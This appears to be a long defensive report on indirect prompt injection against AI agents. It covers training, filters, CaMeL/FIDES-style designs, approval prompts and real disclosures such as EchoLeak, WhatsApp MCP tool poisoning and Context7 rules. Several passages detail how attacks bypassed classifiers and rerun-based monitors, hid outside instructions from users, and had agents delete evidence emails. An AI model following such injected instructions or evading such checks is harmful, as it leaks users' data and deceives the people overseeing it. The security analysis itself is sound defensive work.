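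This is decent evidence that the collections were repetitive, but it doesn't establish that repetition caused the difference in hijacking. The two tools differ in other ways, and the Qwen model trained on PISmith's attacks also completed more clean tasks. It may have been more likely to follow instructions in general, whether from the user or the attacker. Training models on equal-sized random samples from one tool, some varied and some repetitive, would separate these explanations better.

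The last column of the table shows that fine-tuning also reduced the share of clean tasks Llama completed, from 40% to between 15% and 17%. Some of its apparent resistance may be an inability to finish any task, including the attacker's. The team suggests that models learn to refuse or abandon a task whenever a document contains something phrased as a command. Reinforcement learning usually did less damage, but its single reward is zero both for an agent that stops early and for one that obeys the attacker, so it doesn't distinguish between the two mistakes.

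The team's own method, PIPETTE, changes both the attacking model and the defending model. The attacking model earns an extra reward when a successful injection uses a strategy that the collection doesn't yet explain. The defending model learns to check its actions against the user's task, and gets feedback on individual tokens as well as on the final outcome. The attacks PIPETTE collected scored about 0.60 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama for how well they explained outside attacks. This comparison favours PIPETTE somewhat, because its attacker trained on the same kind of score.

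Adaptive attacks hijacked between zero and four of the 40 tasks on each of the three models tested this way. Qwen completed 65.0% of clean tasks, slightly more than before training. The improvement is large, but attacks still succeeded on up to 10% of tasks, and other teams have not yet attacked the method the way Nasr and colleagues attacked its predecessors.

### Filters and hidden checks

A filter is usually a separate model, smaller than the agent's, that classifies text as safe or unsafe before the agent reads it, or checks the agent's output afterwards. Developers built PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector by further training BERT, a small language model from 2018, on a mix of ordinary prompts and known attacks. Filters are popular because a company can add one without retraining the agent's model.

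The attacks that got past filters often looked harmless. One was a note saying that, under a new company policy, anyone who reschedules a meeting must also delete a temporary file. Real offices have rules like that, so a filter that blocked every such sentence would block a lot of ordinary mail. Nasr and colleagues found that the filters already raised more false alarms than other defences. Combining several filters didn't stop the attacks either.

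Filters can also prevent the agent from completing the user's task. Zorz notes that a tool like PromptGuard throws out the whole email when it finds an attack. In the retailer's case, this would remove the customer's complaint and any evidence in the conversation that something had gone wrong.

Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. That is reasonable if many attackers copy known texts, but the experiments didn't measure how many do.

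Data Sentinel and MELON look for the effect of an injection instead of its wording. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails, the text has presumably distracted it, and the system flags the text. The attackers beat this check by redefining the task. When the user wanted to know whether a message was positive or negative, the injected text described that judgement as a step towards deciding whether the message was spam. The model could then pass the check and still answer the spam question instead of the user's.

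The MELON defence runs the agent normally and then runs it again with a harmless request to summarise the tool results. If both runs produce the same tool call, the call probably came from the outside text and not from the user. An attacker who knows this can write an injection that takes effect only when the agent isn't summarising, which raised the attack success rate from 76% to 95%. The 76% is perhaps more troubling, because the search program achieved it without knowing anything about the defence.

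### What developers report for newer models

Developers publish safety results for a new model in a system card. VentureBeat compared the cards available in mid-2026 and found little consistency in how they covered prompt injection. OpenAI reported a single score for GPT-5.5 on known attacks that arrived through connected services. Google published no injection benchmark for Gemini 3, and Meta used AgentDojo to test its protective software. Only Anthropic showed how attack success rates grew with repeated attempts.

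Much of what is known about how often attacks succeed over many attempts therefore comes from tests of Claude models. The rates below for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat's report on its February 2026 card, and the others from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Gray Swan, the security firm behind two of the tests, works with Anthropic on them.

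| Claude model | Test | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding, no safeguards | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | – | 57.1% after 200 |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | – | 5.5% after 15 |
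| Fable 5 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | – | 2.8% after 15 |
| Mythos 5 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | – | 2.6% after 15 |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | – | 2.0% after 15 |

Repeated attacks on Opus 4.5 were not independent. If they had been, the 4.7% success rate for a single attempt would have grown to about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The actual rates were 33.6% and 63%, which suggests that the model resisted reliably in some situations and was much weaker in others.

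Small differences between models in this table mean little. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, like earlier pairs, are one underlying model with different safeguards, mainly for biology and cybersecurity. Yet Fable 5 and Mythos 5 scored 2.8% and 2.6%, and the gap between either and Opus 5 is only a few times larger than the gap between the two. The fall from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5 is easier to take seriously because the test and the number of attempts stayed the same.

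Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser test scenarios. If those scenarios had been a random sample of the situations a browser agent meets, the result would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%. They were not a random sample, and attackers will look for situations the test left out. Later releases seem to have kept improving. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes Mythos 5.1 as more robust to indirect injection.

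The clearest public result for Google's Gemini 4 comes from PromptArmor, a security vendor. Its *FrontierBreach* benchmark tests models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, using attacks derived from real attacks. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark with any successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon. This implies that the model resisted every attack in the other benchmarks that PromptArmor knew of.

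### Why published rates differ so widely

The attack success rate against Opus 4.6 was 0% in a coding environment and 78.6% in a graphical interface, with the same number of attempts. VentureBeat describes the coding environment as constrained. An agent that operates a graphical interface reads whatever appears on the screen and can click on almost any of it, which leaves more room for both the injection and its effects. Extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before acting, was also on in the graphical test. A single attack success rate for Opus 4.6 would therefore mean very little.

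Some researchers also calculate success rates by dividing successful attempts by all attempts, while others count a scenario as broken if any attempt succeeds. PISmith's published success rate of 68.75% against Qwen is the share of tasks that it broke at least once during training. The human competitors' 100%, on a selected set of scenarios and defences, combines the whole group's results, so no single participant had to reach it.

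In a larger contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, competitors made more than 272,000 attempts against a range of models. Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised* reports that every model failed at least once. With that many attempts, a model could fail once and still have a tiny failure rate per attempt. Attackers also had to hijack the agent without the user noticing, which most tests don't require. AgentDojo would count an agent as hijacked if it obeyed an injection and then mentioned it in its reply, even though that reply could alert the retailer's employee.

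Grading introduces further errors. AgentDojo's code can check whether an email was sent, but some tests use another language model to judge the result, and Nasr and colleagues found that these judges can also be fooled. According to *Gray Swan*, a reference page on the firm, Gray Swan and Anthropic found grading mistakes in an established benchmark they had used for Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic published the corrected figures.

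Results also depend on which cases are tested. He and colleagues chose 40 tasks on which an unprotected model had failed, so their 10% comes from a harder test than all of AgentDojo would be. Commercial interests probably also influence which cases are tested and reported, since security vendors have a reason to look for failures and model developers have a reason to report successes.

The most informative comparisons change one thing at a time. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) proposes an adaptive method of this kind, drawn from a study of 14 models. The retailer could do something similar on a small scale by planting instructions in test tickets, running its own agent on a copy of the database, and letting the tester revise each text after it fails. It could then repeat the test with one tool removed or one filter added. Like every rate in the tables above,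 the resulting rate would apply only to the agent and attackers tested.

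## System designs that limit what an injected instruction can do

An injected instruction does harm only when the software around the model carries out the tool calls that result. Developers can therefore assume that the model will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions, and limit what the software does in response. Most of these limits work the same way however the attacker words the text, which is their main advantage over training and filters.

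The oldest of these designs is least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the access its task needs. As described so far, the support agent can query the whole customer database. Suppose instead that the ticketing program looks up the sender's account and gives the agent a database credential that works only for that account and expires in ten minutes. If the sender asks for another customer's record and the model complies, the database rejects the query.

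OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends using short-lived credentials of this kind and placing checks as close as possible to the effect they limit, such as a spending threshold in the payment system itself. It also warns that permission to use a tool does not cover everything the tool can do. In its example, an agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and amount may be within the agent's limits, but nobody authorised it to enter a contract.

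Writing such limits into the prompt is a poor substitute, because a rule that holds for one model may fail for another. In *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), five configurations of DeepSeek and Claude models prepared a product offer from an invented customer profile, while a planted memo claimed that the offer had to include the customer's age, gender, income and occupation. When the prompt restricted the use of these details, the models still put some of them into the tool call in 40 of 90 sessions. Under the strictest wording, the two DeepSeek configurations disclosed nothing, but the three Claude configurations disclosed some details in 8 of 18 sessions. The session counts are small, and no data left the test machine.

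### The Rule of Two

Least privilege can also apply to combinations of access. According to Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session, until models can reliably detect and refuse injections:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it changes state or communicates externally.

These are close to the three conditions for data theft, but they also cover an undeserved refund, because the refund tool is a sensitive system and using it changes state.

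The retailer has three ways to comply. It could let the agent read only messages from trusted senders, which would defeat the purpose of a public support desk. It could disconnect the customer database and have the agent answer only general questions about delivery and returns. Or it could let the agent read tickets and records but have an employee send the replies. Meta also allows an agent to send messages on its own to trusted recipients, but limiting replies to the address that opened the ticket wouldn't protect other customers' records, because the attacker may have opened the ticket.

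An agent may change which of the three properties it has during a session if the change breaks the path from injection to harm. For example, it could do research on the open web, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it accesses internal systems. An agent that needs all three properties at once should have human approval or another reliable check. Meta supports the rule with reasoning and examples, not measurements, and acknowledges that an agent that follows the rule can still give a misleading answer or make mistakes.

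### Two models and a fixed plan

Many useful agents need all three properties. In 2023 Willison proposed splitting the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads outside text. A quarantined model reads the outside text and has no tools. Ordinary code stores the quarantined model's output under a name such as "summary 1", and the privileged model can use the mail tool to send "summary 1" without reading it.

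Another approach is to fix the plan before any data arrives. The model lists the tool calls it needs from the user's request alone, and the program rejects any others, so an email can't add a step. IPIGuard relaxes this by letting the agent make extra calls that only read data. The AttriGuard paper (He et al.) tested IPIGuard on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Static attacks succeeded 3.4% of the time on average, compared with 16.9% without a defence. The agent also completed more ordinary tasks, 73.9% instead of 57.6%, partly because a fixed order of steps stopped it from pausing to ask the user what time it was.

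A fixed plan doesn't protect the arguments of the planned calls. If the plan is to look up the order mentioned in the email and reply with the details, an attacker who wrote the email still chooses the order number.

### CaMeL on the support agent

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), combines the two-model design with labels on data. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program, makes the tool calls and attaches two labels to every value, one for its sources and one for its permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy function written in ordinary code checks the arguments and their labels and returns "allow" or "deny".

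Suppose the employee asks the agent to check whether the newest ticket is about a double charge, and to reply. The privileged model receives this request and the tool descriptions, but not the ticket. It might write the following program.

| Step | Sources of the result | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fetch the ticket | The sender, and the mail system for the address | The sender and staff |
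| 2. Have the quarantined model find the order number | The sender | The sender and staff |
| 3. Query the database for payments on that order | The database, and the sender through the order number | The account holder and staff |
| 4. Have the quarantined model draft a reply from the ticket and payments | All of the above | Anyone who may read both |
| 5. Send the draft to the address in step 1 | – | – |

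For the last step, the retailer's policy allows a message to go out only if its recipient is permitted to read everything in it. An honest customer who writes from her registered address is both the sender and the account holder, so the interpreter allows the reply.

If an attacker's email contains instructions to look up another customer's order, it cannot add a tool call, because the program already exists and the quarantined model has no tools. The email may still fool the quarantined model into returning the other customer's order number. Step 3 then retrieves that customer's payments, which only she and the staff may read, and the draft inherits the restriction. At step 5, the interpreter finds that the attacker is not a permitted reader and blocks the message. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a sandbox, which restricts a program's access to files and networks, would not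 block the message. If the sandbox permits outgoing mail, the agent can send the data in an ordinary-looking email.

CaMeL normally checks each tool call as the program reaches it, so a plan may fail at the last step after all the work is done. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before the program starts. Their software converts the program into a finite-state machine and tests it against rules about whole sequences of steps, such as

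AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted)).

AG means "in every state on every path", so this rule forbids the program from ever sending money when untrusted data determined the recipient or the amount. Other rules can require something to happen eventually, such as closing every ticket. If a plan breaks a rule, the checker returns the offending path and the privileged model tries to repair the plan. The method simplifies loops, so it also rejects some safe plans.

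### What the labels guarantee

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models such agents in a small formal language and states the guarantee precisely. If a program labels some data as untrusted, changing that data cannot change any value that passes a test for being trusted. An attacker who keeps rewriting the email may eventually get past a trained model, but still cannot affect a value that the policy requires to be trusted.

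The guarantee depends on correct labels and policies. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), these systems also assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. A backdoored planning model or a compromised mail parser would break that assumption. The interpreter may also be a weakness, because *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that Python features such as exceptions and dynamic typing prevent strong guarantees about how information flows.

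False content can get through even when the system works as designed. The quarantined model reads the attacker's email while drafting the reply, so the email might cause it to describe one payment as two and promise a refund. The reply would use the correct tool and go to the correct recipient, and the policy would allow it because the attacker is permitted to read his own payment records. The retailer could prevent this error by having ordinary code count the payments. There is no similar fix for a summary of the week's complaints, which one email might slant or leave empty.

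### Information-flow labels in FIDES

CaMeL writes its program before reading the data. Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), instead applies labels to an ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses each step after seeing earlier results.

Each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label listing its permitted readers. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any part of it is, and its readers are those permitted to read every part. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D another, only B and C may read a text based on both. FIDES can then enforce two policies:

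- a tool call with real consequences needs a trusted label;
- a message may go only to people who are permitted to read its contents.

In a plain agent loop, the first customer email would make the whole context untrusted, and the agent could take no consequential action afterwards. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted fields in variables and showing the planning model only their names. A quarantined model can answer questions about a variable in a format that limits how much information the answer can carry. If it must answer yes or no to whether the email complains of a double charge, the attacker controls one bit. The retailer may decide that one bit is safe enough to act on, but a free-text answer would get no such exception and would stay labeled untrusted.

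FIDES tracks data that the agent copies into a message or file, but it doesn't prevent all leaks. Someone who can watch which tools the agent calls may learn something from its choices. Preventing that would mean blocking almost every outwardly visible action after the agent had read a secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive. *Flowsh* (2026), which builds similar labels into a command shell for agents, describes another compromise, in which data may go to an unauthorised reader only if no untrusted text could have influenced the decision to send it.

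In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without its policy checks, and none against FIDES with them. The attacks were static, though that matters less for a defence that doesn't depend on an injection's wording. A bigger caveat is that the team labelled as untrusted exactly the fields that the benchmark's attacks used, whereas a retailer has to label its data without knowing which fields an attacker will use.

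### The cost in completed tasks

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with comparable task performance. Other teams later measured a much larger drop in task performance. The table gives the share of AgentDojo tasks completed when there was no attack. The FIDES figures are averages over the benchmark's four environments.

| Design | Model | Without the design | With it | Measured by |
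|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | GPT-4o-mini | 63.5% | 30.0% | Wen and colleagues |
| CaMeL | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.6% | 38.0% | He and colleagues |
| CaMeL | Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8% | 37.0% | He and colleagues |
| FIDES with policy checks | GPT-4o | 84.3% | 50.0% | Costa and colleagues |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent, but the basic agent was also subject to policy checks. With Gemini, CaMeL increased the average time for a task under attack from 11 to 165 seconds and used about ten times as many input tokens.

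The teams that measured CaMeL were proposing rival defences. All of these models are also old by the standards of late 2026. Better models should reduce the loss in task completion, since part of it comes from models mishandling variables. When Costa and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, the share of travel tasks FIDES completed rose from 41% to 68%.

The policy will stop the agent from completing some tasks whichever model it uses. Many banking tasks in AgentDojo require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is designed to prevent. Costa and colleagues found that the right sequence of actions depends on the retrieved data in about 44% of banking tasks but only 5% of office tasks. The share of tasks the retailer's agent could not complete would similarly depend on how often a ticket determines what the agent should do next.

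### Isolated memory and causal tests

Two designs from 2026 give up the guarantee to keep more of the agent's flexibility. AgentSys, by Wen and colleagues, builds on their finding that injected text succeeds more often when it enters the context early and so stays there longer. The main agent never sees a raw tool result. Before each tool call, it lists the fields it needs, such as a name and an order number, and a short-lived worker model with no memory of the conversation extracts them from the result. If the worker tries to call a tool that could change something, another model compares the call with the user's request. If that model rejects the call, a further model deletes instruction-like passages from the tool result and the worker starts again.

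On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, combining isolation with the checking and cleaning models cut attack success from 30.7% to 0.8% and slightly increased the number of tasks the agent completed. Isolation alone cut attack success to 2.2% but reduced completed tasks from 63.5% to 56.1%. Attacks that a program repeatedly refined succeeded 2.1% of the time overall and 6.9% of the time in the banking tasks. A field for a customer's name can still contain a sentence addressed to the main agent. The code also doesn't strictly enforce the list of fields, because it requires only that the worker's answer be valid JSON, a standard data format.

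AttriGuard tests whether retrieved text caused a tool call. When the agent proposes a call, AttriGuard reruns that step with the same user request and earlier actions but a weakened version of the retrieved text. It rewrites structured data as plain sentences, and it rewrites "You should send the report" as a statement that the text says the report should be sent. If the proposed call doesn't appear in the rerun, AttriGuard blocks it. If the rerun calls the same tool with different arguments, another model checks whether the call still fits the user's request. The agent keeps working from the original text, so its arguments stay accurate.

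No static attack succeeded against AttriGuard on AgentDojo. He and colleagues then let an adaptive attacker make up to 200 attempts on each of 61 cases. The attacker succeeded in 6.6% of cases with Gemini and 9.8% with Llama. The same kind of attack broke MELON, the older defence that reruns the agent, in 82% of cases with Gemini. The adaptive test used a stricter rewriting setting than the main test of how many tasks the agent completed. In a separate comparison with GPT-4.1-mini, the stricter setting reduced completed tasks by about three percentage points. Tasks took roughly three times as long with AttriGuard as with no defence.

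For the support agent, a customer's request to send a replacement to her new address appears only in the retrieved text, just as an injected instruction does. By weakening that text, the method might remove the legitimate tool call along with the malicious ones.

### Enforcement in the operating system

Agents that run shell commands can do harm without using any tool the developer thought to restrict. In *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (November 2026), Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues moved the check on an agent's actions into the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Every program must go through the kernel to open a file or a network connection, whichever model or framework started it.

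The Argus system records what the user typed and derives permissions from it, such as the right to modify one folder. It pauses network transmissions, deletions of existing files and changes outside the project until it finds a matching permission. In the paper's example, the user asks an agent to fix a failing test, and a file contains an instruction to upload a cloud credential. The agent can edit the project as usual. When a process reads the credential, Argus marks the process, and the mark spreads to the upload program that receives the data. Argus then stops the connection and kills only the upload program. The agent sees a failed command and continues with the test.

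When fixed rules don't settle a case, Argus uses a separate language model to decide, so this defence also depends partly on a model's judgement. Across four models and 126 attack runs, its defence success rate ranged from 61.1% to 100%, with a mean of 74.1%, and the agents kept at least 96.8% of their task utility. That is weaker protection than CaMeL showed on AgentDojo, although the benchmarks differ. However, a company can add Argus to an existing agent without rewriting it, whereas CaMeL requires a new orchestration layer.

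Kashyap and colleagues exclude attacks that use only authorised operations, such as writing wrong content into a file the user asked to edit. Argus would probably help the support agent less than a coding agent, because the support agent's replies all go through the same mail server and the network destination doesn't show whether the recipient is correct.

### Human approval

For the support agent, human approval could mean that an employee reads each draft before sending it. OpenAI discusses a similar agent and notes that approving the message doesn't change the fact that the agent has already read sensitive records, or stop a leak by another permitted route. The retailer would still need to limit what the agent can read.

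People also get tired of approving actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' file use and found that user review was a factor in 105. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval, and some users had turned off prompts because they would otherwise face hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. The reports can't show how often approval prevents harm, because people are unlikely to report a blocked attack.

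*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, turn on automatic approval more often than less experienced users but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be tired of approving each step, or they may have reasonably switched to watching the whole job.

An attacker may also influence what the person sees. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research in which people rarely noticed a compromised agent deceiving them, and other work in which the agent carried out a different action from the one approved. The support agent's explanation of a draft is therefore weak evidence that the draft is safe. Ordinary code should show the employee the recipient's address and whose records the message contains.

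Asking users for approval less often may preserve their attention for the requests that matter. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a deployed system for scientific computing in which agents edit files in the user's project without asking. By default, they need approval to write files outside the project or submit a computing job. The restriction on outside files also protects the approval system, because an agent that could edit its own configuration might change its permissions.

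### What products use

Approval prompts are the most visible of these controls in products. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most production prompts show a raw command on a single line. Devin, a commercial coding agent, asks users to approve a plan instead of each step. Systems that ask only when an action looks risky were still confined to research in May 2026. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, which found that users often have to choose between approving actions repeatedly and relying on automated review that they can't inspect.

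Google's Workspace assistant, which uses Gemini to work with mail and documents, enforces some limits in code. It combines user confirmation with URL sanitisation and rules on chains of tool calls, according to Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*. A central policy engine holds the settings, so engineers can respond to a new attack faster than they could retrain a model. Google simulates attacks with and without each improvement, but Gavish gives no success rates.

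CaMeL, FIDES and the newer designs have mostly appeared as research systems. One likely reason is that a company adopting them has to label its data, write policies and, for CaMeL, replace the agent's tool-calling loop. The simpler restrictions don't need any of that. The retailer can use its existing access controls to limit each database credential to one customer's account.

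## Attacks on AI products connected to live data

Security researchers have successfully attacked several products that organisations already use and that have the same kind of access as the retailer's agent. They usually report a flaw to the vendor privately, then publish an account of it, known as a disclosure, once the vendor has had time to respond. Many flaws get a number in a public catalogue, the CVE list, and a severity score from 0 to 10.

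### An email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from the mail and files they can open. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal some of that material by sending an employee a single email. They named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) retraces the attack from Aim's disclosure.

When an employee asks Copilot a question, a search finds relevant emails and documents and adds them to the context window. The attacker's email sits in the mailbox until a question causes the search to retrieve it, which puts the attacker's text in the same context as internal files. The email contains instructions to take the most sensitive details from that context and put them into a web address in the answer.

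Microsoft used a classifier to screen incoming text for injections. The researchers got past it by wording the email as an ordinary business request to the human recipient. They also added a line, supposedly for compliance reasons, asking that the answer not mention the email, so the employee would see no sign of an outside message.

Copilot had no tool for sending mail, so an attacker needed another way to get the stolen details out. A link in Copilot's answer could include them in its address and send them to the attacker's server when an employee clicked it. Microsoft's software removed outside links from answers, but it missed links written in a less common format. The researchers then replaced the link with an image, which the chat window loads automatically, so that nobody had to click anything. The window loaded images only from approved sites, but these included a Microsoft Teams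 service that fetches other web pages. The researchers pointed the image at that service, which passed the request on to their server with the stolen details in it. The employee would have seen something like a broken image.

In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison (2025) recognised his three conditions for data theft in the attack on Copilot. A company that looked for them in a list of Copilot's tools could easily have missed the third, a way to send data out, because the data left through the way the chat window displayed answers.

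Microsoft partly fixed the flaw in April and completed the fix on its own servers in May, before Aim published on 11 June. Customers did not have to do anything, and Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips such links and images from outside content. Microsoft reportedly also added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts. Using these options removes the attacker's entry point, but Copilot may then miss mail the employee needs.

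*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that Microsoft scored the flaw at 9.3, while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave it 7.5. Both rated it as an attack that needs no account and no action by the user. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection used to take data out of a production AI system. Willison saw it as an extended version of attacks that had already worked on a dozen products, in which the victim had to click a link. His description seems fairer, and it implies that the main advance was that no click was needed.

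A related flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. Invisible text in an email could make the agent search the inbox for sensitive data and then open a web address containing that data. The request came from OpenAI's servers, where Deep Research runs, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring might not have recorded it. OpenAI learned of the flaw in June 2025 and fixed it in early August. The disclosure contained no evidence of victims.

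### Instructions in a tool's description

Attackers can also reach the context window through a connector, because the model reads a description of every available tool. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) named this attack "tool poisoning". The firm, which sells security software for agents, published a demonstration six days later, *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025).

The researchers connected Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to two servers that used the Model Context Protocol. One was a genuine connector to a WhatsApp account, and the other was their own server, which offered a tool that returned a fact of the day. The tool's description contained hidden instructions to change the recipient of any outgoing WhatsApp message to a given number and to attach the earlier chats. When the user next sent a message through the agent, it went to the researchers' number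 together with the chat history in the agent's context. The agent never called the fact tool. Sandboxing the malicious server would not have helped, because the server only had to supply a description. WhatsApp's encryption did not help either, because the agent was sending messages as the user.

The user had two chances to notice the attack. Some programs show a tool's description before the user approves it, but the researchers' server first gave a harmless description and changed it the second time the server started. The programs did not tell users about such changes. Cursor also asked for confirmation before sending the message, but its dialog showed an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like the single word "Hi". The user would have had to scroll far to the right to see the stolen chats.

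Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes a variant that is harder to spot. The malicious tool description tells the model to do nothing until a phrase such as "thank you" appears, and then to forward the whole conversation. An attacker could instead use a pattern that matches passwords or account numbers, to collect only conversations likely to contain sensitive data.

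Invariant Labs then repeated the WhatsApp attack without a malicious server, by sending the user a message. The original text failed, but the researchers obtained the user's contacts after making it resemble the end of a data record from the WhatsApp tool. They thought the injection was harder because models may give tool results less authority than tool descriptions, which is the aim of the training described earlier. This explanation is a guess based on one setup, but it suggests that a connector's author has an advantage over a stranger who sends a message.

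Invariant ran these attacks in its own test setup and described no victims or vendor fixes. It advised being careful about which servers to connect. A program could at least defeat the delayed-change attack by asking for approval again whenever a description changes.

### Documentation for coding assistants

In March 2026, the security firm Noma Labs disclosed a flaw in Context7, a connector that gives coding assistants up-to-date documentation for software libraries. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* reports more than eight million downloads of Context7, though automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

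Upstash's Context7 let the maintainer of a library add "Custom Rules" for AI assistants to the library's entry. It delivered these rules along with the documentation and did not remove malicious instructions from them. A programmer who trusted Context7 was therefore also trusting whoever wrote the rules for the libraries it listed. The instructions would reach an assistant that could read files and run commands on the programmer's computer. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail*, an attacker could use them to steal credentials from the files where programs keep their passwords, or to delete files.

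Upstash added filtering, and the security vendor PointGuard AI reported no confirmed exploitation at the time of disclosure. The experiments on twelve defences give little reason to think that filtering will stop an attacker who adapts to it. Filtering is also difficult here because programmers use Context7 to have the assistant follow the documentation, and a genuine rule may well require it to run a command or edit a configuration file.

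News coverage called the flaw critical, but VulnCheck's *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions* rates it medium, at 6.4. The score reflects potentially high harm to connected systems but none to Context7 itself, which lowers the total. It also reflects the attacker's need for some privileges on the service. Companies that run coding assistants will care mostly about the connected systems, so the medium rating should not reassure them much.

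### Memory that outlasts the session

In 2023, Greshake and colleagues tested a mock assistant whose notes carried an injection from one conversation to the next. AI products now also have permanent memory.

OpenClaw, a personal agent, keeps its memory in ordinary files. According to a summary of research by Failure First, some files hold its character, its rules and a profile of its owner, while another, which the agent updates by itself, holds facts and preferences it has learned. The program loads all these files into the context at every session. The researchers tested the agent with live connections to Gmail and the payment service Stripe. An email that gets one sentence into the memory file on Monday could therefore affect a payment on Friday, even if the owner has deleted the email by then. The attacker also no longer needs the malicious text and the valuable data to be in the same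 conversation.

AI Shield Daily's *ChatGPT Atlas Blocks Only 1 in 17 Phishing Attempts* (2026) describes an attack on ChatGPT's memory called Tainted Memories, which relies on cross-site request forgery. In this old technique, a malicious web page makes the visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in, and that site accepts it as the visitor's own. The forged request stores instructions in ChatGPT's memory. Storing them doesn't require prompt injection, which happens later, when the model reads its memory. The instructions are saved to the user's account, so they apply on every device where the user logs in, and replacing an infected laptop would not remove them.

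Attackers can also use web pages to plant memories through the model. Tech Jacks Solutions' *DeepMind's 'AI Agent Traps' Research* describes a Google DeepMind paper on hidden page text whose effects persist across sessions. For the retailer, the simplest precaution would be to give the support agent no memory between tickets. If the agent needs memory, ordinary code could restrict what it stores to a few fixed fields.

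### Browser agents in the summer of 2026

A browser agent acts on web pages where the user is already logged in, so it can reach mail, files and shops without anyone setting up a connector. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported on four disclosures about agents made within about ten days in July 2026. According to Adversa AI, they concerned Claude for Chrome, ChatGPT's connectors, memory poisoning and browser extensions.

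Anthropic's Claude for Chrome extension offers nine built-in tasks, each of which starts when the user clicks. The firm Manifold Security found that the extension did not check whether the click was real, and that any other extension in the browser could forge one with six lines of code. Claude would then read the user's Gmail, Google Docs or Calendar. Manifold rated the flaw's severity high, or critical for users who had turned on "Act without asking", because Claude then read the data silently. The attack used no deceptive text. It is a traditional confused deputy problem, which is easier to fix than prompt injection because ordinary code can check whether a click came from a person.

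In May, the security firm LayerX had demonstrated a different attack on the same extension. CyberScoop reported that LayerX's researchers altered the interface to remove the labels around passwords and other sensitive information, then prompted Claude to share files with an outside server. They could also prompt it to delete emails that would have revealed the attack. A company investigating afterwards would find actions by a legitimate agent in a legitimate account, and might not find all of them.

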